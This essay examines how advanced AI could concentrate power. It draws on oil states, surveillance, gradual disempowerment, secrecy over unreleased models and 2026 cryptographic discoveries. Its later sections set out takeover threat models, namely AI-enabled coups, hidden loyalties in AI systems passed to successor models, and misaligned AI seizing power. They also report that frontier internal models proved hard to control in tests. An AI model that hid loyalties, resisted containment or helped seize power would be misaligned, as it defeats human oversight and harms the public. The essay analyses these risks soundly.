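A ruler with oil money can pay an army but still needs people to serve in it. The literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues that nuclear weapons remove that need too. Scarry (2014), in *Thermonuclear Monarchy*, objects that one leader can use them to kill millions of people. Richard Nixon contemplated using them four times, and John F. Kennedy three times. As Gregory (2014) explains in *Scarry thoughts*, Scarry's main contrast is that conventional war "allows many levels of consent" while nuclear war allows none. A legislature can refuse to declare a conventional war, and soldiers can refuse to fight it. Scarry traces the importance of soldiers' consent back to the *Iliad*. She also reads the US Constitution's Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, as giving the people a second chance to withhold consent after Congress has given its own.

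*Absolute power*, in Business Standard, calls this argument "highly abstract" and points out that Congress gave up most of its power over war long ago. The point about Congress is strong, since presidents have fought many conventional wars without a declaration. Publishers Weekly's *Thermonuclear Monarchy* review finds Scarry's main arguments clear but doubts the relevance of some of her examples. Scarry also makes soldiers sound freer than they usually are. A conscript who will go to prison if he refuses has hardly consented. Still, an army of unwilling conscripts may desert or fight badly, which is not a risk with missiles.

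Nuclear weapons free a ruler from depending on other people only in the decision to use them. A ruler cannot use them to collect taxes or guard a palace, or to break up a demonstration without destroying the city where it takes place. This helps explain why a country can have nuclear weapons and otherwise remain a democracy, even if Dahl was right that control of these weapons is a form of guardianship.

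### Cameras and protest

Surveillance is more useful for ruling at home. It helps a ruler find opponents before they find one another, and gives him some of the information he would otherwise get from a free press. It also takes fewer people than a network of informers.

*AI-tocracy*, a paper by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, examines surveillance in China. According to Tucker, research by Yang and his co-authors shows that more state surveillance reduced protest, and that protest in turn led the state to invest more in advanced technology. If so, unrest that might once have won concessions can lead the state to acquire better tools against the next protest. The political scientist Xu Xu compared Chinese counties as they introduced digital surveillance systems, and reported in 2021 that the systems led to more spending on public security and more arrests of political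 activists, but fewer public goods. Selectorate theory would suggest that a government that can identify its most determined opponents has less need to keep everyone else content.

These earlier results come from one country that was already authoritarian, and the systems studied still relied on human police to make arrests. AI could reduce the work further. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* points out that governments have had the data to investigate dissidents for decades, but AI lets them investigate on a large scale. It gives examples from democracies as well, such as the use of facial recognition to identify and punish protesters, and reports that China has invested in police robots. These examples show what AI makes possible, but not how much it has reduced dissent.

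### What if machines did nearly all the work?

A government with oil revenue needs fewer taxpayers, and one with cameras needs fewer informers. AI that could do most human work might replace both groups, along with soldiers, officials and judges. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, that governments and companies would then lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, much as some oil states neglect their citizens. Companies now need people as workers and customers, so they benefit when people are educated and well paid. If companies and governments earned their money from machines, they would no longer have that benefit.

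In an earlier version of the argument, Drago wrote that such AI would be more like coal or oil than like the plough or the steam engine, because it takes great wealth to develop and only a few companies would control it. Oil is the better comparison because it needs far fewer workers than coal mining, which used to take huge workforces whose strikes could bring a country to a halt. Drago also told the Limitless Podcast that governments and companies will not necessarily stop caring about people when they lose the incentive to care. Losing it would tempt rulers to neglect people, but some rulers resist such temptations.

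People might also lose their influence without anyone trying to take it, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes. In this scenario, companies replace their staff with AI because their competitors have done so. Less of the economy's income then goes to workers, who have received about 60% of it in the United States for over a century. People have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what they want. The government collects more of its tax from AI companies and less from citizens, so it has less reason to educate them or listen to them. It automates its army and police because rival countries are automating theirs. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Each of these decisions may be sensible for the people who make it.

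Kulveit and colleagues think people might become much richer while losing nearly all their influence, a comfortable outcome that resembles Mumford's "magnificent bribe". In a worse version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich by standard measures.

Taxing AI companies to pay every citizen an income could prevent poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would also make people more dependent on the state. Citizens would lose the power they have as taxpayers to threaten to withhold money from the government, and the government would gain similar power over them because they would rely on its payments.

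This could be a slow route to technological tyranny if company owners or officials end up controlling the machines. If the AI systems themselves end up in control, or nobody does, people will still have lost their power, but not to a human ruler, which is a different problem.

The argument also requires AI to replace nearly everyone. If machines did 95% of the work but still needed people for the rest, those people could bargain very effectively. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, and collapse only when few are left for people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critical paper, observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted AI progress. That assumption has held up well since Kulveit and colleagues wrote, but progress in software does not by itself produce machines that can repair a water main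 or patrol a street.

### Could votes and laws outlast economic need?

Many people who produce little already have political influence. Politicians court pensioners, for example, because they vote. Selectorate theory can explain this. Politicians need voters to win a fair election, whatever those voters produce, so the winning coalition would still include millions of people even if machines did all the work. Similarly, someone who owns shares in an AI company could live on the dividends without any useful skill. If courts protect voting and property rights, people may not need economic power to keep their freedom.

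Evidence from oil partly supports this reply. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith examined how oil and foreign aid affected freedoms and open government in 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. They combined measures of civil liberties, access to radio, large strikes and published tax figures into one index. In countries with the smallest coalitions and growing unrest, extra oil or aid revenue worth 10% of the economy lowered the index by about a fifth of a standard deviation over the next five years. In countries with large coalitions, the extra revenue had no significant effect.

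Ross calculated that a large oil discovery would harm democracy more in a poorer country than in a richer one. If a country of 20 million people discovered enough oil to export $10 billion worth a year, it would lose 0.93 points on his 10-point democracy scale if its average income were $800, but only 0.16 points if its average income were $8,000. He noted that large discoveries had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll found that Guyana's huge recent discovery had not fundamentally transformed its politics either.

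So established institutions can survive when the government needs less tax. But no country has tested whether they can survive when the government doesn't need its people for anything else either. The Norwegian government collected oil money but still needed Norwegians to run its ministries, teach in its schools and serve in its army. Oil exports were about 13% of Norway's economy in 1995, compared with 46% in Kuwait, so most of the country's income still came from people's work. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also looked only five years ahead, and their failure to find a significant effect in democracies does not prove there was none.

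Consumers could keep some influence as well. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests boycotting technology companies that help suppress dissent, and cites OpenAI's decision to abandon Sora, its video generator, as evidence that such companies respond to financial pressure. But a boycott works only if the participants have money the company wants. A government or AI company that provided most of their income could also punish them for boycotting.

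The order in which machines replace people may therefore matter. Suppose AI does most of the work in offices and factories, but people still serve as police officers, soldiers and judges. A president who cancelled an election would need thousands of them to obey, and many might refuse. Voters would have lost much of their economic power, but they could still rely on other people to enforce the result of an election. If the police and army were machines that took orders only from the president, he could cancel the election without needing other people to obey. The experience of oil-rich democracies gives some reason to think democracy would survive the loss of voters' economic power, but almost no reason to think it would survive a machine police and army.

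The neighbouring island's council can dismiss its engineers because the guards at the plant will escort them out and let the second team in. If the engineers replaced the guards with doors that opened only for them, the council would still have the legal right to dismiss them, but it couldn't get the second team in to supply the water it needs.

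## What happens to democratic freedoms when a few hold the decisive knowledge?

The neighbouring island's council can dismiss its engineers, but first somebody has to notice that they have done something wrong. Suppose the engineers send a tenth of the farms' water to a friend's golf course. A farmer has to find out that water is missing and understand that the drought doesn't explain it. He then has to complain to someone who can demand an answer, and gather enough support to make the council act. If only the engineers understand the plant, they can stop him at any of these steps without breaking a law.

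| Step | What the farmer needs | What stops him if only the engineers have the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Find out | Records of where the water went | The engineers keep the only records |
| Understand | An independent expert to read them | Every expert works at the plant |
| Object | A court or council that can test the engineers' answer | The judges have to ask the engineers for the facts |
| Organise | A way to find allies in private | The engineers can see who is meeting whom |
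| Remove | Someone else who can run the plant | Nobody else can |

If the farmer needs all five steps and each works 90% of the time, independently of the others, he succeeds about 59% of the time. If secrecy cuts the first step's success rate to 10%, his chance falls below 7%. Making the other four steps perfect would raise his chance only to 10%, so good courts and fair elections can't make up for people not knowing what to complain about.

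In real politics, people can skip steps. Voters often throw out governments whose policies they never understood. The philosopher John Dewey argued in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that the wearer of a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. Likewise, the farmer can see that his beans are dying. But people can't feel some harms, such as a stranger reading their messages or slight contamination of their water over twenty years, and they need someone with the right knowledge to tell them.

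### Can a ruler know enough?

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central authority could collect most of the knowledge that matters, because an economy depends on facts about particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half empty. These facts change too quickly to send to a planning office, and statistics leave out the details that make the facts useful. Prices convey some of this information instead. If a source of tin dries up, the price rises, and thousands of people use less tin without knowing why.

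In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) argued that technology might overcome this limit. He described democracy and dictatorship as two systems for processing data. Democracy spreads information and decisions among many people, while dictatorship gathers them in one place. He thought the Soviet Union made worse decisions than the United States partly because nobody could process so much information centrally. AI can do this, and machine learning works better with more data. A government with a billion people's records in one database would therefore get much better algorithms than one that respected privacy and had partial records on a million. Centralizing information, once the main handicap of dictatorships, might become their "decisive advantage".

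How much the bigger database helps depends on the question. A survey of a million randomly chosen people can measure public opinion to within about 0.1 percentage points. Surveying a billion would improve this to about 0.003 points, which is more precision than any policy needs. But if a disease affects one person in 100,000, the smaller database would contain about 10 cases and the larger one about 10,000. Harari's example was a government that made everyone hand over their DNA and medical records, and his argument holds for rare diseases.

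Machines can also get around officials who hide bad news, but they help less with Hayek's problem when the knowledge doesn't exist yet. A farmer, for example, may not know whether he would give up his olive trees until he sees next year's price for water.

Events since 2018 have only partly matched Harari's predictions. A few organisations lead in AI, and the studies of Chinese counties support his expectation that new technology would make people easier to monitor. But no dictatorship has taken the lead. In December 2026, US agencies credited American companies with models that could solve some of the hardest open problems in mathematics. Harari also expected data to become the most important asset, but AlphaZero, the chess program he used as an example, taught itself in four hours by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees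 fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that learning by trial and error is now one of the techniques behind the rapid progress of frontier models. This technique requires enormous computing power, but it does not depend on collecting a billion people's medical records.

Harari's prediction that AI would "probably always obey its human masters" has also held up poorly. Mills's sources said the newest internal models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Harari's claim about efficiency remains open. The growth figures that Blattman and colleagues compared end in 2010, too early to show whether AI helps dictatorships more than democracies.

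However, a government that knows far too little to solve Hayek's problem and run an economy well can still know enough to prevent anyone from replacing it. Planning the use of tin requires knowledge of every mine and factory, but stopping a protest may require only the names of its organisers.

### Who knows about whom?

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff asked three questions about knowledge: "Who knows?", "Who decides?" and "Who decides who decides?" The last two are about who has the authority to share or withhold knowledge, and where that authority comes from. She thought internet companies had taken this authority. People can read what they and others post online, but the companies also use those posts to predict what people are likely to do next, and they keep the predictions hidden.

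Suppose the island's engineers put a water meter in every house to find leaks. They can also see from the readings who is away, who has a new baby and which farmhouse had forty visitors the night before a petition appeared. The islanders learn nothing similar about the engineers. They might agree to meters for finding leaks, but nobody has asked them about the other uses.

Matthew Hamilton's *Digital Domination* treats this as a loss of republican freedom. He imagines a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because he fears that ring advertisements will appear on his other devices and spoil the surprise. Nobody interferes with him, but he changes his behaviour to suit an algorithm that he can't control. Hamilton admits that little is at stake here. His political examples are more serious, and in them the people affected had little say, even where a company decided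 well. Myanmar's military used Facebook to incite hatred of the Rohingya minority, which left a foreign company to decide what to block. Before an important Turkish election, Elon Musk agreed to censor some content on X, the platform he owns. When Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, OpenAI blocked his access.

Users can leave a platform, but Hamilton argues that avoiding all such data collection would mean disconnecting almost entirely from the internet, even for work. Those who left would still live under politicians whom other users had elected. He accepts that newspapers and television have long posed a similar threat. One difference is that everyone who buys a newspaper gets much the same pages, so critics can point to what it printed, while each user of a platform sees a different feed and only the company can see them all.

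### How much can platforms change minds?

Hamilton writes that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to sway election results in the United States and Britain, but nobody has shown that it changed either result. He also cites an experiment published in 2014, in which Facebook altered the emotional content of nearly 700,000 people's feeds without telling them. The effect was real but tiny, with people who saw fewer positive posts using about one fewer positive word per thousand.

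He concedes that newer research dispels some fears about algorithms. In a 2024 study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, automated accounts copied the viewing histories of real YouTube users and then followed only the site's recommendations. On average, they watched less partisan material than the users chose. Guess and colleagues found in 2023 that replacing Facebook's and Instagram's algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election had no significant effect on users' polarisation.

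AI chatbots may be more persuasive, perhaps because of how they are trained rather than the information they have about a person. In a study published in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference, while training models to persuade helped much more but tended to make them less accurate. Those models are already old, so the result is weak evidence about today's best ones.

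Hamilton thinks platforms' potential influence compromises freedom whether or not they use it. This follows from the republican view, but how much influence they could have is still a factual question. A company that could shift only a handful of votes would have little power over an election, however unaccountable it was. The studies of feeds don't answer that question, because they measure what platforms do in normal use, not what they could do if they tried.

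Small effects can also matter if a company chooses whom they reach. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, about 61 million Facebook users saw a message encouraging them to vote. Bond and colleagues estimated that it produced 340,000 extra votes. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain later asked what would happen if a platform showed such a message only to people likely to support its favourite candidate. The platform would not have to change anyone's opinion, and no user could tell from their own screen that it had chosen who saw the message.

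Researchers who want to measure this power often need the companies' permission. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took part in the 2020 election research and controlled the data. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission".

### Atomic secrets

Companies usually hide data because it is worth money, while governments hide some knowledge because it could kill people. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was unusually broad, restricting all data about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them or using that material to generate power, unless the government released the data. The restriction covered scientists' new ideas as well as existing government documents, so people later called such information "born secret".

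Secrecy about bomb designs is easy to defend because citizens can debate whether their country should have atomic bombs without knowing how to build one, and nobody can take back a published blueprint. Congress also created checks by putting five civilian commissioners in charge instead of the army and requiring them to keep a committee of eighteen members of Congress informed. Nobody on the first island, by contrast, has the right to inspect what the engineers keep secret.

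But the secrecy soon protected officials as well as the public. In a 1947 memo, the commission told staff to withhold documents about human experiments that might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The public did not learn of this until the 1990s. Secrecy also failed to preserve the American monopoly for long. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies.

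In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The author had pieced it together without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. The episode shows how hard it is to contain an idea that others can work out. It also shows that government control of knowledge can be contested, since the magazine could fight the order in court.

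The political theorist Dennis Thompson suggested in 1999 that a democracy may keep secrets as long as the decision to keep them is public. Voters can then debate what officials may hide, how long they may hide it, and who inspects it, without seeing the secrets. By this standard, a law that openly restricts bomb designs may be acceptable, but a secret instruction to hide human experiments is not.

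### Models that only their makers can use

In November 2026, Mills reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. She also reported that many employees no longer believed these models could be safely released, and that people inside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources were anonymous and the comparison was imprecise, but the public had seen some of the results. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 150 years.

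A company that withholds a model good at breaking into computers may protect many people, but its own staff can still use the model, and outsiders can't easily tell how. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself. If a company can use its best model to find weak points in a proposed law, while the officials writing that law have only the public model, the officials are in the same position as the island's judges.

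Some people want the companies to keep their strongest models in-house and give outsiders the benefits through products for business, science and mathematics. This could do a lot of good without putting a dangerous model in everyone's hands. But the companies would decide who gets help and with what, much as the engineers decide who gets water.

The US government sees more of unreleased AI models than the public does. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines these models more thoroughly than people realised, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". This review gives someone outside the companies a chance to find dangers and object to them, which is better than no check. But it fails Thompson's test, because voters can't debate a policy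 that the government keeps secret.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps passwords, bank transfers and private messages secret. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described two attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result was harder to check. Even a computer-checked proof often needs a human expert to confirm that it proves the right statement.

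Publication is riskier when a weakness affects systems that people rely on. According to VandeHei, at least three companies had been talking privately with the government since the summer: Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google. The companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The public heard officially on December 2, when the NSA and two other federal agencies announced in a joint statement that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both descriptions could be true, but outsiders had no way to judge. As Paoletto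 noted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, the NSA did not specify which systems were affected.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They urged everyone to move to newer encryption standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers and don't share these weaknesses.

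The public still doesn't know exactly what the government asked the companies to do. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei also reported that the administration had requested a pause, but did not know whether every company had agreed. The companies' statement did not mention a request. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA pushed back on these accounts on December 8. Revealing whether officials requested a pause would not help anyone break a code.

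The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) opposes slowing the research but supports careful disclosure, with time to assess a discovery and protect the systems it affects. People trust cryptography because experts have spent decades openly trying to break it. Goldwasser also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical discovery. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others may find them too. Her company sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that commercial interest.

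Continuing the research creates something worth stealing. The NSA says foreign intelligence services are actively targeting AI companies (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). A pause would reduce what they could steal, but defenders would know less if another country made the discovery first. On the evidence so far, Goldwasser's case for continuing the research is stronger than the case for a pause, and the companies have a good case for withholding their methods. Publishing an attack while banks and hospitals still use the weak systems would help criminals immediately.

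Who gets to decide is more troubling. The NSA protects American communications but also spies on foreign ones, so it may benefit from a weakness that everyone else needs to fix. Its record includes both good and bad uses of secrecy. In the 1970s, IBM discovered a powerful code-breaking method while designing a US encryption standard. After talking to the NSA, IBM kept the method secret but built the standard to resist it. In 2006 the government approved a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted. Researchers soon showed that it could contain a back door, and the government withdrew it after leaks in 2013 strengthened this suspicion. People who had to trust the agency could not easily tell whether it was using secrecy well or badly. In 2026 the NSA did warn the public, and sooner than the companies expected.

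Independent cryptographers could examine the new findings in confidence and report whether the official description of the danger is fair. This would let people outside the companies and the government check that description without publishing the attacks.

The companies have given no date for publishing their methods. They plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, but other organisations may take longer. Even after everyone has moved, a published attack might let people read old encrypted messages they had stored. The methods may therefore need to stay secret for years, but the names of the affected systems probably don't. If the government set a date for reviewing each kind of secrecy, people would at least know when to object.

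## How could advanced AI put power in a few hands, and how likely is it?

The five engineers have power because the island has only one desalination plant. AI does not yet have a single supplier. Several companies sell models of similar ability, so a customer who falls out with one can switch to another. People who fear that AI will put power in a few hands expect this to change, perhaps because one company pulls far ahead or a head of government takes control of the best models. These are predictions about machines more capable than any on sale today, so the evidence for them is thinner than the evidence about autocrats or oil.

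### More than a monopoly

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) sets three conditions for an extreme case. AI must help one actor or a small group gain economic, political or military power, or power over what people know. They must use that power to severely disempower most people. And their position must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The engineers are just as entrenched, but they rule 200,000 people rather than most of the world.

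An ordinary monopoly is not entrenched in this way. The AI industry has several near-monopolies. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. These companies can charge high prices and decide whom to supply first. But large customers can design their own chips, and the companies are still subject to governments. Courts can break them up, and the US government restricts which chips Nvidia may sell to China.

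The market shares also mean that someone could control most of the world's AI hardware by controlling only a handful of organisations.

### What could make a coup easier?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a state. The three researchers work at Forethought, which studies rapid AI progress. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and that even an established democracy could fall. They identify three risk factors.

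The first is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. Plotters have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and every extra person makes a plot harder to keep secret. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is less than 1%, compared with about 95% for a plot that needs only ten people.

Each participant in a coup also has to guess whether enough others will join, which is why scholars model coups as coordination problems, according to the LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration*. The post argues that democracies prevent coups mainly because people see the elected government as legitimate, many officials can block an illegal order, and professional norms require soldiers to refuse one. These safeguards don't stop a plotter whose machines obey only him. Davidson and colleagues worry most about armed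 forces. They expect militaries to be cautious about replacing soldiers, but think competition could lead them to rush. Loyal AI systems in civilian offices could also help a president censor and monitor opponents until few limits on his power remained.

The second risk factor is hidden loyalty. An AI system might appear to serve the law and the public while secretly serving a few people. Every copy of the model would share this loyalty, and if AI systems also design their successors, it could pass from one generation to the next. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI projects are most likely to attempt this. They present it as a danger of future systems and do not claim to have found it in existing ones.

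The third is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. A few senior people in a company or government could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to gradually gain enough power to stage a coup. This requires the smallest change from current practice, because companies already have models that outsiders can't use.

In a shorter forum post of the same name, Davidson and colleagues (2025) compare such a coup with a takeover by AI itself. In both cases a superhuman AI seizes power, either for the small group that controls it or, if it is misaligned, for itself. Solving alignment would prevent an AI takeover but could make a coup easier, because a plotter needs AI that obeys, and unreliable AI might turn on the plotter. Mills's report that the newest internal models are hard to control is therefore worrying in general, though it also gives plotters a reason to hesitate.

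A coup would give the plotters control of only one country. Davidson and colleagues think the best strategy for someone who wanted to control the world might be to first take over whichever country leads in AI.

### Power without a coup

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report, describes a wider set of routes in *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. People might seize existing institutions, become rich enough to bypass them, or interfere with the public's ability to understand what is happening.

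One economic route is the familiar one, in which governments stop depending on their citizens. Hadshar adds a second, in which one company or country could outgrow everyone else. She notes that no company now earns as much as 1% of the world's GDP. If one did, and its income then doubled every year while everyone else's stayed the same, it would have more than half of the world's income after seven years and more than 99% after fourteen. But the company would have to buy land, energy and machines from the people it was outgrowing, and governments could tax it or seize its assets. Hadshar calls the economic routes quite speculative and says many complications make the second less likely.

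AI can undermine public understanding even if nobody intends it to. AI development may be too fast or too secret for outsiders to follow, and people may come to rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that made them. Powerful people could also use AI to lobby every legislator with individually tailored arguments and offers. Hadshar says researchers have studied this route least, and she doubts it would be enough on its own. But it would make the other routes more likely to succeed, because people can't resist a change they haven't noticed.

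She illustrates the combination with an invented company, Apex AI, which automates AI research in 2029. Fearing China, the US government puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex and a rival 60% of the country's AI computing power, the council's models predict economic collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could take over openly but don't need to.

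Every added detail makes stories like this less likely, even though they are easy to believe because each step follows naturally from the last. They are useful because they show that no single step has to be illegal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a future in which elections continue and "the candidate who offers people the nicest material sops wins", while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. According to Qureshi, who interviewed her, Hadshar doubts that checks and balances that evolved over centuries to work at human speed will work at AI speed. The oligarchs in her scenario know what they are doing, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual disempowerment in which people could lose their influence without anyone planning it.

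### Could one company overpower a state?

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that countries will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Cotra's example is that AI can now find so many software flaws that developers have to use AI to fix them in time. This works as long as the defenders' AI is about as good as the attackers'. If one company's AI became far better than everyone else's, armies and police forces would have to rely on that company for protection, even against the company itself.

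Cotra wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for about two years. That still seems true. In November, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first, second and third, less than a month after another Google model took first place.

She fears that a small lead in time could become a large lead in ability. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its rivals. At an ordinary pace, that lead amounts to three months of progress. If AI makes research ten times faster, it amounts to two and a half years of ordinary progress. Rivals that speed up in the same way three months later will stay that far behind until progress slows down.

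Whether this happens depends on how strongly AI speeds up AI research. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the early stages of this feedback loop may already be visible because AI coding agents have become crucial to AI engineering, though that does not establish a tenfold speed-up. They also cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. For example, a company that designs a new weapon in a week gains little from a three-month lead if the factory takes two years to build.

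### Do cheap and open models spread power?

Two trends work against the concentration of power. The best open-weight models, which their makers cannot take back, are only months behind the leading companies' models. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score is also falling, by about 13-fold a year according to a September 2026 estimate from the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. If the engineers' knowledge fell in price this fast, the islanders could soon afford a second plant.

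The two trends mainly spread abilities that the leading companies have had for a while. A hospital that needs a competent assistant can use last year's model, but that model may not be enough for a country defending itself against hacking by this year's best model. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* credits open models with preventing power concentration, but warns that society needs strong defences against their misuse.

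People with the same model are also not equally powerful. As the LessWrong post notes, running AI on a large scale still requires hardware from a few suppliers. A company with 1,000 times as much computing power as its rival can run 1,000 times as many copies of the same model, and may also be able to make each copy more capable. In Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, James Tillman argued in November 2026 that some models now keep improving as they use more computing power on a task, even far beyond what they typically used per task in training. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, already did this. It ran 1,600 simulations per move in training, but played better when it had time for many more. If general models increasingly work this way, open weights will spread power less than they seem to, because the best results will go to whoever can pay for the most computing.

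### Who would resist?

People who are powerful now have strong reasons to stop anyone from overpowering them. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post for Forethought's newsletter, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) argues that this is the main obstacle for an AI company that tries to do so. Its own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The company's data centres are on land that some government polices, and its executives can go to prison.

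The US government's recent record only partly supports this argument. On September 29, 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the document leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or imposes penalties. The government seems to have declined to use its power in this case. But VandeHei reports that the administration privately rejected or pulled back several models, which suggests that it can restrain companies when it wants to.

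Voters and state officials also have some power. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from technology investors and an OpenAI co-founder. In October 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the fund had received no new donations in the previous quarter, while funds that support AI safety had become a major force in the election. That same week, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children. These events show that AI companies cannot simply buy the political results they want today, though nothing here would stop a superintelligence.

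A government strong enough to restrain an AI company is also strong enough to take it over. One reader told Cotra that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and would bring its own risk of concentrated power. Hadshar warns that more government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Government resistance is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a company would end up ruling, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a president who controls the company's models would.

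Other countries might resist such a president. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines or build a perfect missile defence, leaving the enemy without a nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to do this, and others who expect spying to make any lead short-lived. These are reasons to doubt that one country would rule the world, but they are less reassuring for that country's own people, because foreign missiles do not protect them from their ruler.

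### Is AI a normal technology?

The arguments so far mostly assume that AI will become superhuman and that superhuman ability brings power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute these assumptions. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

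A published summary of *AI as Normal Technology* gives two of the paper's reasons. First, exam results and benchmarks are poor guides to what AI can do in the economy. Second, human power comes from using tools rather than from raw intelligence, so a very capable AI need not be powerful. On this view, an AI that could plan a perfect coup would have no army unless people gave it one.

A later guide in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter addressed common confusions about the essay and compared it with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superhuman. In a February 2026 study with Stephan Rabanser, they examined the gap between what AI systems can do and what they do reliably. This gap would matter a great deal to someone attempting a coup, who may not get a second try. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

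In slides for a related paper, Narayanan advises worrying about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence". He argues that many proposed defences against superintelligence would themselves concentrate power in companies and governments. If AI is a normal technology, those defences would risk putting power in a few hands without preventing anything worse.

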